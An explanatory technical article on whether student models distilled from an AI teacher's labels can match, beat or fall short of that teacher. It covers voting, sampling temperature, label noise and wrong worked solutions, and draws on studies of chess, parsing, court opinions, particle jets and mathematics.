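Suppose a teacher is always wrong on 10% of messages. Occasional random errors on the other messages affect another 5% of all labels, so its accuracy is 85%. A student with enough data learns which label the teacher gives most often for each message. If the student always gives its most probable answer, it is right on 90% of messages and copies the teacher's mistakes on the other 10%. Its accuracy is 90%, five points above the teacher's and equal to the teacher's majority-answer accuracy.

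The same reasoning applies to any teacher, if the student learns its probabilities perfectly and gives the most probable answer. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives the equivalent limit for repeated votes on questions with two possible outcomes. Every input on which the model is right more than half the time ends up right, and every input on which it is right less than half the time ends up wrong. This can hurt as well as help. The three teachers below all have the same label error rate on a task with two labels:

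| How often the teacher is right | Accuracy of single labels | Majority-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time on every message | 75% | 100% |
| Always on 75% of messages, never on the rest | 75% | 75% |
| Always on 60% of messages, 37.5% of the time on the rest | 75% | 60% |

A student of the last teacher could learn its probabilities perfectly and still score 15 points below it. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) plots five such cases, all with a single-answer accuracy of 75%. In one, accuracy falls and then rises as the number of votes grows. Real models can also change direction. The paper cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as they added votes.

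If a teacher's labels have accuracy a, the accuracy of its majority answers can fall no lower than 2a − 1, because the messages it labels wrongly at least half the time can make up at most 2(1 − a) of the total. For a 90%-accurate teacher, that minimum is 80%.

The bank can narrow the range by asking the teacher twice about each message in its audit. Suppose a is the share of all labels that are right, and b is the share of messages for which both labels are right. For a task with two labels, the result in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* implies that the majority-answer accuracy lies between 2b − a and 3a − 2b. With a = 85% and b = 80%, the range is 75% to 95%. Asking more times would narrow the range further, and *Best-of-∞* (2025) describes a way to decide how many samples each question needs.

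### Why the student's temperature matters

A student reaches the accuracy of its teacher's majority answer only if it gives its own most probable answer, but language models often sample instead. A student that had learned the 85%-accurate teacher's probabilities and sampled at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the teacher's random errors as well as its systematic ones, so it would also be 85% accurate.

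Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. They say that a model achieves transcendence if it outperforms the best of the experts whose data it trained on. In their set-up, a randomly chosen expert labels each input, and the student has unlimited data and can represent any function. Ordinary training then makes the student's probabilities equal to the average of the k experts' probabilities:

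f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

When the student samples from these probabilities at a temperature of 1, its accuracy is the average of the experts' accuracies, so it cannot exceed the best expert's (Proposition 1). If one expert is the only teacher, the student's accuracy equals that expert's.

A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most probable answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 raises the right answer's share to 69%, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 98%. Zhang and colleagues show that a low enough temperature makes the student outperform its best source exactly when the student's most probable answers are better than that source's. This condition always holds for a single expert that answers at random with some fixed probability and otherwise answers correctly (Proposition 3), which nearly describes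 Teacher A.

A student can also outscore its teachers when they are several experts with different specialities. Suppose three experts each know a different third of the questions and guess among four options on the rest, so that each scores 50%. On any question, their average probability is 50% for the right answer and about 17% for each wrong one. A student that learns these averages scores 50% if it samples its answers and 100% if it always gives the most probable one.

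Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained three models with 50 million parameters each to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the board or the rules. The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001 but, as Proposition 1 predicts, did not surpass their players at a temperature of 1. The model trained on players up to 1500 did not improve on them at any temperature.

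Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder and different players blunder in different ways, because the most popular move would then avoid most of the blunders.

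The researchers suggest that the third model failed to improve because better players make more similar moves. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does. Most of the mistakes left at 1500 would then be ones that players share. In common positions, the moves in the third training set were less varied than in the other two. But the comparison covers only three models, and the measure leaves out most middle-game positions because they occur only once in the data. A small model that plays without being given the board position may also be unable to get far beyond 1500, whatever games it trains on.

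*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controlled the errors more tightly. The researchers invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and created simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on text from 100 of these experts. At a temperature of zero, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, although each expert was wrong about 80% of the facts. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

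Each simulated expert repeats its own false beliefs consistently, so a student trained on one expert could not have averaged them out. The gain came from many experts with different false beliefs. For the bank, adding more AI teachers would help only to the extent that their errors differ, and language models tend to share some errors. Abreu and colleagues found that shared misconceptions can be partly overcome if experts write mostly about subjects they know, because correct statements can then outnumber false ones even when most experts are wrong. With enough experts of this kind, the student approached 100% accuracy, although each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

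### Students that memorise wrong labels

All these results assume that the student learns how probable each label is for a given kind of input. Large neural networks can instead fit every individual label in their training set, including the wrong ones. Kaplun and colleagues give the example of a training set in which 20% of the cat images are labeled "dog". The most frequent label for a cat is still "cat", so a student that learned the most frequent label would classify every cat correctly. But a large network that fits all the training labels mislabels up to 20% of new cats as dogs. It behaves as if it were sampling at a temperature of 1, even though it always gives its most probable answer.

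A nearest-neighbour classifier, a much simpler method, shows how this can happen. It gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. If 20% of the training cats have the wrong label, about 20% of new cats will have a mislabelled cat as their nearest neighbour, and the classifier will get them wrong. More data does not help, because the classifier uses only one label for each prediction. If it took a vote among many neighbours, most of the errors would disappear.

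Kaplun and colleagues removed much of the noise by adding a second round of training. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with 20% label noise, and it was 81.3% accurate on new images. They then used such networks as teachers to label images from a collection of five million, and trained students on those labels. A student trained on one teacher's labels reached 86.8%. With ten teachers, one of them chosen at random to label each image, the student reached 90.0%, and with the majority label of all ten it reached 90.2%. The random choice was almost as good and took a tenth as much computation per label. With that many images, a student can no longer easily memorise each label, so it has to learn what similar images have in common.

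Even purely random errors can therefore lower the accuracy of the bank's student to that of its labels. The risk is greatest if the bank trains a large student on the same 10,000 messages many times. Using more messages or making fewer passes through the data reduces the risk, and some training losses also correct for noise.

### Students that fail to copy systematic errors

The student of a single teacher in that experiment gained 5.5 points. The teacher always gives the same image the same label, so repeated sampling would class all its errors as systematic, and a perfect copy would have stayed at 81.3%. The student did better because it did not learn which images the teacher got wrong. Those errors depended partly on which training images happened to have wrong labels, and the student had no simple rule for reproducing them.

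The exact ceiling therefore applies only to a student that learns the teacher's errors. A student may lack the capacity to represent them, or its earlier training may make the correct answers easier to learn. A larger student does not necessarily copy more of the errors, since it may also have learned more before distillation.

But failing to copy the teacher is useful only if the student departs from it in the right direction. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses this for models with numerical outputs. If t₀ is the truth, t the teacher's output and s the student's, and E stands for the average over inputs, then

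E(s − t₀)² = E(t − t₀)² + E(s − t)² + 2E[(s − t)(t − t₀)]

The terms on the right measure the teacher's error, the student's failure to imitate the teacher, and how the two are related. The student beats the teacher only if the third term is negative and larger in magnitude than the second. This happens when the student's predictions tend to be lower than the teacher's where the teacher's are too high, and higher where they are too low. A student that is merely too small for the task departs from the teacher's predictions in all directions and does worse than the teacher.

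*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports both effects in particle physics, where models classify the sprays of particles that collisions produce. A student with 1,000 parameters was as far from its teacher after distillation as the same student trained without a teacher. Larger students, however, picked up mistakes specific to their own teacher. Distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, but it pulled students towards the teacher's errors where they would have done better than the teacher if trained alone.

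Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, work out exactly when a student corrects fixed errors in one simple case. The teacher assigns one of two labels to each input and mislabels a share ρ of each class. The student is a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features of the input, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. Inputs of the same class have similar features, inputs of different classes have unrelated ones, and no feature marks the inputs that the teacher gets wrong. The student's prediction for an input depends partly on that input's label and partly on the labels of similar inputs, most of which are right. When ρ is low enough, the other labels outweigh a wrong one, and the student can reach 100% accuracy. When ρ is above a threshold, which is less than one half, they do not, and the student is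 exactly as accurate as its teacher.

Even above the threshold, the student is less confident about the wrong labels than about the right ones. Dang and colleagues make use of this by combining the two models' outputs:

(1 − ξ) × teacher's label + ξ × student's probability

Suppose the teacher labels two messages 1, but the first should be 0. The student gives the first message a 0.7 probability of being a 1 and the second a 0.8 probability. Both are above 0.5, so the student alone repeats the teacher's mistake. With ξ = 2, the combined values are 0.4 and 0.6, and both messages are labeled correctly. With ξ = 3, the values are 0.1 and 0.4, so the second message is mislabeled. According to the theorem, every ρ below one half has some value of ξ that gives 100% accuracy as the amount of data grows. For ridge regression, which predicts numbers instead of labels, the researchers prove that the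 best combination beats the teacher at almost every setting of the two models' penalties.

Choosing the right ξ requires some ground truth. In the regression case, the best value is 0 if the true values match the teacher's predictions and 1 if they match the student's. The teacher's outputs on unlabelled data would be the same either way, so they can't settle the choice. A small set of expert labels is enough, and the bank already has some from its audit.

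The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that errors are spread evenly among similar inputs. Teacher B violates this assumption because all the messages most similar to a pending transfer have the same wrong label, so averaging over them repeats the error. Gains on real images were also far smaller than in the theorem. In one test, Dang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the teacher's training labels for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. At the penalty setting where the teacher did best, the teacher was 57.7% accurate, the student alone was 47.3% accurate, and combining the two gave 59.0%. At weaker penalties, the student alone beat its teacher by at most 3.3 points.

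## Do students match, beat or fall short of their teachers in practice?

Students have beaten their teachers in some experiments and fallen short in others. One student, trained on the answers of the large model DeepSeek-R1, beat it by eight points at classifying court opinions. Another learned to describe chess games and made false claims exactly as often as its teacher. Separately counting the teacher's errors that a student corrects and the teacher's correct answers that the student gets wrong helps explain the difference.

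### Fixed errors and lost answers

Suppose the bank's teacher and student both classify 10,000 new messages, and the teacher gets 9,000 right. The student may get some of those 9,000 wrong (lost answers) and some of the other 1,000 right (fixed errors). If the teacher's accuracy is a, and the student loses a share L of the correct answers and fixes a share F of the wrong ones, then

student's accuracy = a(1 − L) + (1 − a)F

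and the student beats the teacher only if

F > L × a / (1 − a)

For a 90%-accurate teacher, a / (1 − a) is 9. Out of 10,000 messages, the teacher labels 9,000 correctly and 1,000 incorrectly. If a student gets 3% of those 9,000 wrong, or 270 messages, it must correct more than 270 of the teacher's 1,000 errors, or 27%, to beat the teacher. It has to choose the right category for those messages, and with 77 categories it can easily replace one wrong label with another.

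A better teacher is harder to beat. A student that loses 3% of its teacher's correct answers must fix more than 9% of the errors of a 75%-accurate teacher, but more than 57% of the errors of a 95%-accurate one. It could not beat a 98%-accurate teacher, because out of 10,000 answers it would lose 294 correct ones and have only 200 errors to fix. We should therefore expect most reports of students beating their teachers to come from tasks the teachers do badly.

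### Students that beat their teachers

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, trained students to decide whether a Supreme Court opinion was conservative, liberal or impossible to classify. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, classified 2,000 training cases five times each. They kept the 8,300 of these 10,000 solutions that agreed with R1's majority answer for the case, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters. They used no expert labels for this student.

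On the test cases, R1 scored 73.9%, while the student scored 27.1% before training and 81.9% after. The trained student must have correctly answered at least 31% of the cases R1 got wrong, and more if it missed any that R1 got right.

Two other students learned only from solutions that matched an expert's label:

| Training solutions | Number kept | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five per case for 2,000 cases, kept if they matched R1's majority answer | 8,300 | 81.9% |
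| Five per case for 2,000 cases, kept if they matched the expert's label | 7,360 | 82.8% |
| One per case for 5,400 cases, kept if they matched the expert's label | 4,020 | 82.0% |

With about 1,500 test cases, each accuracy has a margin of error of about two points. That makes the three students too close to rank, but all are clearly better than R1.

The vote may explain much of the first student's gain. If R1's majority answers were about 82% accurate, the student did no better than its labels. Guha and colleagues do not report the vote's accuracy, but their counts give a range if the first two students' data came from the same 10,000 solutions, of which 7,360 were correct. If the vote kept all the correct solutions, the training labels were 89% accurate (7,360 of 8,300). If all 1,700 solutions it discarded were correct, the labels were 68% accurate (5,660 of 8,300). The student's 81.9%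 lies between these figures, so the vote could account for the whole gain or for none of it.

The vote had something to work with, because 17% of R1's solutions disagreed with its own majority answer.

Wrong labels do not seem to explain why these students stopped near 82%, since the two trained on data with no wrong final answers stopped there too. One possible reason is that checking against expert labels removes every case that R1 never gets right, so the training data has no examples of the cases where the student most needs to differ from its teacher.

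A student can also outperform its teacher without a vote. In *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, Zhao (2023) had Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, parse English sentences, which means marking how the words group into phrases. After seeing 50 examples parsed by people, Codex parsed the rest of the training set, nearly 40,000 sentences. Zhao then trained a student, the 220-million-parameter model T5-base, on the results. Codex scored 74.5 and the student 77.2 on F1, which measures overlap with the human parse on a scale from 0 to 100. On biomedical text, Codex scored 62.3 and the student 65.6.

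During training, Zhao compared the student's parses of the training sentences with the Codex parses it was learning from, and some of the student's were more accurate. The student had fitted Codex's better parses sooner than its worse ones. Zhao suggests this was because Codex's errors followed no consistent pattern. Learning one wrong parse does not help a student predict the next, whereas correct parses all follow the same grammar. Once the student had learned that grammar, it could apply it to sentences that Codex had parsed badly.

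The student therefore improved on its teacher mainly where the teacher was weakest. Some of this improvement would happen with any student, because almost any alternative is better than a very bad parse. But the student also scored higher than Codex on new sentences, which chance alone would not explain.

Further training pushes the student to fit the bad parses too, so it could be more accurate midway through training than at the end. Zhao does not report how much test accuracy, if any, the student lost this way, but a second experiment suggests that the bad parses did some harm. Zhao trained a student for only two passes through the data, kept the half of Codex's parses that it had fitted best, and trained a new student on only that half. The new student scored 78.1, compared with 77.2 for the student trained on all the parses, and 68.2 compared with 65.6 on biomedical text. Zhao then used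 a student trained on the better half to relabel the other half. A final student trained on both halves scored 78.6, and 69.0 on biomedical text.

### Students that copy their teachers' errors

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) built a chess model that follows requests such as "solid, safe, risk-free chess". Training it required descriptions of how one side had played in each of 30 million cases. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, wrote about three million sets of these descriptions from the moves and a list of measured facts, such as whether the player had castled. Gemma would have needed about 830 hours on a four-GPU machine to describe the 22 million cases that still had none. A one-billion-parameter student trained on Gemma's descriptions needed about 14 hours, so it only had to match Gemma to be useful.

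A program used the cards to count some errors automatically. It flagged any description that made one of five kinds of claim that the card ruled out, such as a sacrifice when there had been none. On 384 test games, it flagged 4.7% of the teacher's descriptions and 4.7% of the student's. The student's rate was 4.5% after full training on all of Gemma's descriptions. Five other students had rates between 4.0% and 5.5%, although they ranged in size from 270 million to several billion parameters.

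The student's claims about individual games were very close to its teacher's. Equal error rates alone would not show this, because a student could fix some errors and add as many new ones. Badanin measured how much the student and teacher agreed, beyond what one would expect for two unrelated games, and divided the result by the agreement between two separate runs of the teacher. After full training, the ratio was 106%, so the student agreed with the teacher more than the teacher's runs agreed with each other. Badanin attributes this to the student always writing its most probable text, which removed the variation that comes from sampling.

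That should have removed many of the random errors too, but the error rate barely fell, which suggests that most of the teacher's false claims were systematic. A version of the student trained only on descriptions that passed the check made false claims in 0.5% of cases, so the student was capable of avoiding them.

Badanin also used a second teacher, Apertus-v1.5-70B. The program flagged 16.5% of Apertus's descriptions, most often for sacrifices that never happened. Students trained on a mixture of both teachers' descriptions also learned to invent sacrifices, and 14% to 19% of their own descriptions contained false claims, so Gemma's more accurate descriptions did little to reduce the errors.

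The final student matched Gemma's error rate but repeated itself more. In large samples, 58% of its short descriptions were distinct, compared with 86% of Gemma's. Even so, chess models trained on the student's descriptions learned to use the text about as well as models trained on Gemma's.

A student can copy its teacher's formatting mistakes just as completely. Guha and colleagues compared three teachers, one of which, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, often left out the marker that the scoring software needed to find its code. It averaged about 2% on three programming benchmarks. A student trained on its programming answers averaged 0.5%, while students of the other two teachers averaged 27% and 30%. Presumably, the student had also learned to leave out the marker.

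### When the student never fixes a label

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, directly counted how many errors were fixed and how many correct answers were lost. They trained students to name a child of a given person. Language models often recall such a fact in only one direction. A model may correctly name the actress Susana Dosamantes as Paulina Rubio's parent but fail to name Rubio when asked for Dosamantes's child.

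The researchers therefore did not ask the teachers to write the answer. Four teacher models scored a list of candidate children by how probable the parent's name was after the phrase "{child}'s parent is", and the candidate with the highest average score became the label. For comparison, the researchers also produced labels by scoring each child's name after the parent's, with and without a correction for names that are common anyway. They then trained small students on each set of labels, three times per set, and tested them on 1,390 of the questions:

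| Accuracy of the labels | Students' accuracy, exact name | Students' accuracy, closest name on a list |
|---|---|---|
| 53.6% | 47.0% | 53.1% |
| 75.2% | 63.1% | 74.0% |
| 90.7% | 77.8% | 88.9% |

In all nine training runs, no student gave a correct full name where its label was wrong, so label accuracy was an upper limit on exact-name accuracy.

The students fell short of that limit mainly because they got names slightly wrong. With the best labels, they lost 146 to 221 of the 1,261 correct answers when the output had to contain a correct full name. When the researchers replaced each output with the most similar name on a list of 8,218, the students lost only 20 to 33 and fixed at most one error.

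The students in this experiment had almost no chance to correct errors in their labels. To isolate the effect of label accuracy, Seo and Lim tested them on the same questions they had trained on, and each student saw each label about 25 times. Apart from a shared surname, nothing about other families could help a student work out who someone's child is. Students learning separate facts like these can only memorise them, whereas a student learning to parse can find a general rule and apply it where the teacher went wrong. The strict limit is therefore evidence about factual recall, but much weaker evidence about tasks such as the bank's, where similar messages usually have the same label.

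In another sense, these students did beat their teachers. The teachers rarely gave a correct answer when asked directly for a child's name, but they were much better at recognising the right name in a list, and the labels relied on that ability. The accuracy of the labels limited the students, and it can be far higher than the accuracy of the teacher's own answers to the same question.

### Fewer mistakes overall, but more of the teacher's

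A student can pick up its teacher's errors and still improve. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* pairs six teachers with five students of about 200,000 parameters each. The task is to distinguish particle jets produced by top quarks from other jets, called background. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it wrongly accepted.

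In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. In all 30, it also made fewer mistakes in total. One of the five students, a standard transformer, made the following numbers of mistakes with the weakest and the strongest teacher:

| | Weakest teacher | Strongest teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mistakes (estimated from its error rate) | about 510 | about 310 |
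| Student trained without a teacher: all mistakes | 514 | 514 |
| Student trained without a teacher: mistakes shared with this teacher | 329 | 211 |
| Distilled student: all mistakes | 459 | 335 |
| Distilled student: mistakes shared with this teacher | 372 | 235 |

When distilled from the strongest teacher, the student made 24 more of that teacher's mistakes than it would have alone, but avoided 203 others. It avoided about 75 of the teacher's mistakes but added 100 of its own, so it did slightly worse than the teacher. The student distilled from the weakest teacher did better than its teacher, avoiding about 140 of its mistakes and adding 87.

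Some jets are so hard to classify that most models get them wrong, so shared mistakes alone do not prove that a student learned them from its teacher. The researchers therefore looked at background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its own teacher had accepted it.

Whether a student beat its teacher depended largely on the teacher's strength. The researchers also compared models by the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background jet. By that measure, ten of the 30 students beat their teachers, some by tiny margins. All five students of the weakest teacher beat it, but none of the ten students of the two strongest teachers beat theirs.

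Unlike the bank's student, these students also learned from the true labels, weighted 0.3 against 0.7 for the teacher's probabilities. The true labels could directly correct the teacher's errors, so the experiment does not show how far students can overcome those errors when they learn only from the teacher's labels.

### AI labels compared with human labels

The bank may care less about whether its student beats the teacher than about whether human labels would have produced a better student. If the number of examples is the same, correct labels should do at least as well, and the advantage can be large. In a further test with a larger student, Seo and Lim changed only the labels for the 1,500 training questions:

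| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the candidates | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| One teacher | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| Four teachers combined | 91.5% | 84.3% |
| Recorded facts | 100% | 92.0% |

The student's accuracy was 92% to 93% of the labels' accuracy in every row. Here, nearly every wrong label cost the student an answer.

On some other tasks, using a teacher's labels instead of human ones makes little difference. In the court-opinion test, expert labels improved on R1's majority vote by less than one point, although R1 wrote the reasoning in both cases and the experts' labels were used only to choose which solutions to keep. Pangakis and Wolken found that students trained on GPT-4's labels performed about as well as students trained on human labels over 14 social-science tasks. The two kinds of student may still have made different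 errors. A student that learned GPT-4's tendency to apply categories too freely would produce more false positives than a student trained on human labels with a similar overall score. Human labels had a clearer advantage in Lambert and Luccioni's experiment, where the largest student did much better with the datasets' original answers than with the teacher's.

AI-labelled training sets are usually much larger than human-labelled ones, because AI labels are so much cheaper. In Zhao's parsing experiment, T5-base could not produce meaningful parses when trained on 50 human-parsed sentences, and it scored 58.0 when trained on 250. Codex parsed nearly 40,000 other sentences using the same 50 as examples, and T5-base scored 77.2 when trained on those parses. Zhao also reports that the best of these methods, which included relabelling half the data, only roughly matched ordinary training on 750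 human-parsed sentences, so for that task and teacher, 750 human labels were about as useful as 40,000 AI labels.

A bank that could afford only 50 expert labels would do far better to use them as examples for a teacher. If it could afford several thousand, it should at least train a student on the expert labels alone and compare the two approaches. A teacher stronger than Codex would take more human labels to match.

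The bank can also use both kinds of label. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, every training jet had a correct label, but all 30 students improved when they also learned from a teacher's probabilities.

### Error type, data and capacity

The experiments differ in what kinds of errors the teachers made, how much data the students had and how capable the students were:

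| Task | Teacher's errors | Training data | Student's capacity | Student compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | Partly random, reduced by a vote | 8,300 solutions to 2,000 cases | Sufficient | 8.0 points higher |
| Parsing, taught by Codex | No consistent pattern | Nearly 40,000 sentences | Sufficient | 2.7 points higher |
| Chess descriptions | Mostly systematic | 3 million sets of descriptions | Sufficient | About the same error rate |
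| Family facts | One fixed label per fact | 1,500 facts, repeated often | Sufficient to memorise the labels | 1.8 points below its best labels, after matching names |
| Mathematics, programming and science | Not separated by type | 1.2 million solutions | Probably too low | 8.9 points lower |

The chess students had by far the most training data, but the extra data did not help because the three million sets of descriptions repeated the same kinds of false claim. More data helps when the errors have no pattern. Zhao trained a small student on increasing numbers of labels from one teacher, and the student's parse was better than its label on a growing share of sentences.

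Capacity matters most when the task has rules for the student to learn. Zhao also trained T5-base on 500 human-parsed sentences and used it as the teacher, which scored 74.2. A student of the same size trained on the teacher's labels scored 79.2, while one with 60 million parameters scored only 73.1. The teacher's errors evidently did not limit students to its own score, since the larger student beat it by five points. The smaller student fell short because it could not learn enough from the labels.

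The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the student and teacher differ in size. Guha and colleagues trained their main student, which has 7 billion parameters, on solutions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. The student averaged 55.3 over 12 benchmarks and the teacher 64.2. The student trailed on every benchmark, sometimes narrowly, except JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where it led by 72.4 to 69.9. The student's smaller size probably explains much of the average gap, but the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of wrong solutions.

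In the same study, the less accurate teacher produced the better students. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B on average and was 22 points better on JEEBench. Yet when each wrote solutions for the same kind of questions, QwQ's students averaged 1.9 points more than R1's with programming data and 2.6 points more with mathematics data. If the teacher's error rate set the limit for its students, R1's students should have done better. For long worked solutions, something other than the share of correct final answers must also affect how much a student learns.

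## How many wrong solutions can the training data contain before the student suffers?

There is no single error rate at which students start to get worse. One student lost little or nothing when a fifth of its training solutions were wrong, while another lost five points when a quarter were wrong. A third student improved even though every solution it trained on ended in the wrong answer. A solution with a wrong final answer can still be useful training material, which may be one reason QwQ produced better students than the more accurate R1. How much of each solution is wrong and whether the same mistake recurs seem to matter more than the number of wrong solutions.

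### What a wrong solution still teaches

Suppose the bank also wants a small model that answers questions about loans. A customer borrows $1,000 for two years at 10% interest, compounded yearly, and then repays the total in ten equal, interest-free instalments. How large is each one? The teacher writes:

1,000 × 1.1 = 1,100
1,100 × 1.1 = 1,220
1,220 / 10 = 122

The second line should give 1,210, so the correct answer is $121. If the teacher had supplied only its answer, the whole label would be wrong. In the worked solution, only one of the three steps is wrong. That step applies the right rule but gets the wrong number, which the last step then divides correctly.

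Fine-tuning on a solution minimises

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and yₜ is the solution's t-th token. Each token is a small training example of its own, which the student predicts from the question and from everything before it, mistakes included. So the student learns that 122 follows "1,220 / 10 =", which is true.

Real solutions are longer, so a single mistake usually makes up less of them. Solutions to competition problems in *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du and colleagues, 2024) averaged 237 tokens. For *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) checked wrong solutions to hard problems by hand, and in those written by GPT-4o-mini, only 11.7% of the steps were wrong. Solutions to such problems had about 13 steps, so each wrong solution typically had one or two wrong steps.

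In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) compared training on worked solutions with training on bare answers. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to ten digits, and randomly changed digits in a varying share of the training examples. When the examples gave only the answer, test accuracy fell linearly to zero as the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%. When the examples showed the full working, the student still added perfectly with every example corrupted and 70% of the digits changed, but it learned nothing when 90% were changed.

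Much of this is expected when errors are random. With 70% of digits changed at random, the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong one less than 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally common. The bare answers had random errors too, but the same two ten-digit numbers hardly ever occur together twice. The working consists of one-digit additions that recur in every example, so the student had many more chances to see each correct step. Havrilla and Iyer add that a student can look back at several earlier steps in the same solution, so it need not rely on the wrong one.

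### Tests with 20% to 30% wrong solutions

Toshniwal and colleagues ran a much larger test on ordinary mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, wrote many solutions to each of about 6,500 problems from the MATH collection, and the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on them. The training sets held 64,000 to 1,024,000 solutions, and 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the examples in each set were bad. In one series, the bad examples were solutions that the teacher had got wrong. This series stopped at 512,000 because the teacher had not made enough mistakes to fill a larger set. In the other series, the researchers shuffled some of the pairs to match correct solutions with unrelated questions.

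With 256,000 or more examples, solutions with wrong answers did the student little or no harm when they made up as much as 20% of the data. The student tolerated mismatched pairs up to about 40%. When presenting the work, Toshniwal and colleagues gave 20% as the safe limit for low-quality data in general.

These training sets contained many solutions to each problem, about 40 on average at 256,000 examples. With 20% wrong, that meant about 32 right solutions and eight wrong ones per problem. This is close to labelling each message 40 times, so random errors should do little harm, but a dataset with one solution per problem lacks this protection. The repetition may also explain why the student tolerated more mismatched pairs. The mismatched solutions to a question have nothing in common, whereas a teacher that fails on a hard problem may make the same mistake each time.

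Even the unaltered data contained some solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, because Toshniwal and colleagues had kept every solution whose final answer was correct. They tried to remove the flawed solutions from a set of 128,000. Two of their four filters used the 405-billion-parameter teacher's judgment of the reasoning, each with a different prompt. The other two used helpfulness and correctness scores from a separate grading model. The filters removed 6% to 12% of the solutions but did not meaningfully improve the student's score, which was 43.6% without filtering and between 43.0% and 43.8% with it.

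The researchers then read 20 of the removed solutions and found that about 60% were wrong. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If it was 60%, the filters removed wrong solutions amounting to only 4% to 7% of the data, along with many correct ones. Given how well the student did with 20% wrong solutions, a visible gain from filtering would have been surprising. The unfiltered score was also uncertain by 1.7 points, which is enough to hide a small gain.

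Solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning may do more harm when they are common. The same student scored 37.9% when trained on solutions from the 405-billion-parameter model and 30.1% when trained on solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers matched the two sets problem by problem, and all the final answers were correct. From a preliminary analysis, they attribute the gap to wrong reasoning being more common in the smaller model's solutions.

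In *MathScale*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar tolerance with a less accurate teacher. They had GPT-3.5 invent two million mathematics questions and solve them. In a hand check of 100 questions, GPT-3.5 was right on 69% and GPT-4 on 87%. The researchers then had GPT-4 mark the solutions in 5,000 of the examples, and replaced the 26% it judged wrong with GPT-4's own solutions. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, averaged 11.5% over ten test sets when trained on the original solutions, 11.1% when trained on the corrected set, and 10.9% when GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

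Tang and colleagues suggest that even incorrect solutions help the student imitate GPT-3.5's way of writing, but this doesn't explain why imitating the more accurate GPT-4 was no better. A simpler possibility is that 5,000 examples were too few for the quality of the solutions to affect the student's accuracy. The student answered only about 11% of questions correctly, while the same model trained on the full two million examples reached 37.5%. The replacement test is therefore weak evidence about large datasets.

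### How much of each solution is wrong

He and colleagues collected about 42,000 hard problems with correct solutions, then replaced between 0% and 100% of the solutions with ones that reached wrong final answers, written by a model in OpenAI's GPT-4o family. The student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already trained on easier mathematics. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark varied by at most 4.6 points. It scored 47.4% with 20% wrong solutions, 47.8% with 50% and 44.8% with 90%.

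The result changed when the wrong solutions came from another teacher. Cohere's August 2024 Command R model got 87.7% of the final answers wrong, and its student scored only 32.8%. In Command R's wrong solutions, 40% of the steps were wrong, compared with 11.7% in GPT-4o-mini's. A step counted as wrong only if it was illogical or irrelevant, not if it correctly used a wrong number from an earlier step.

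The teachers ranked in the same order when the training data also included solutions to easier sub-problems. The student scored 46.8% with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher for the hard problems, 31.2% with Llama 3 70B (30.2% wrong steps) and 24.6% with an older Command R (62.6% wrong steps).

The results suggest that wrong steps matter and wrong answers do not, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two. The step error rate changed only when the teacher changed, and teachers also differ in how clearly they write and how they set out their work. The researchers estimated each rate from just 60 solutions. They propose adding mistakes to one teacher's solutions as a better test.

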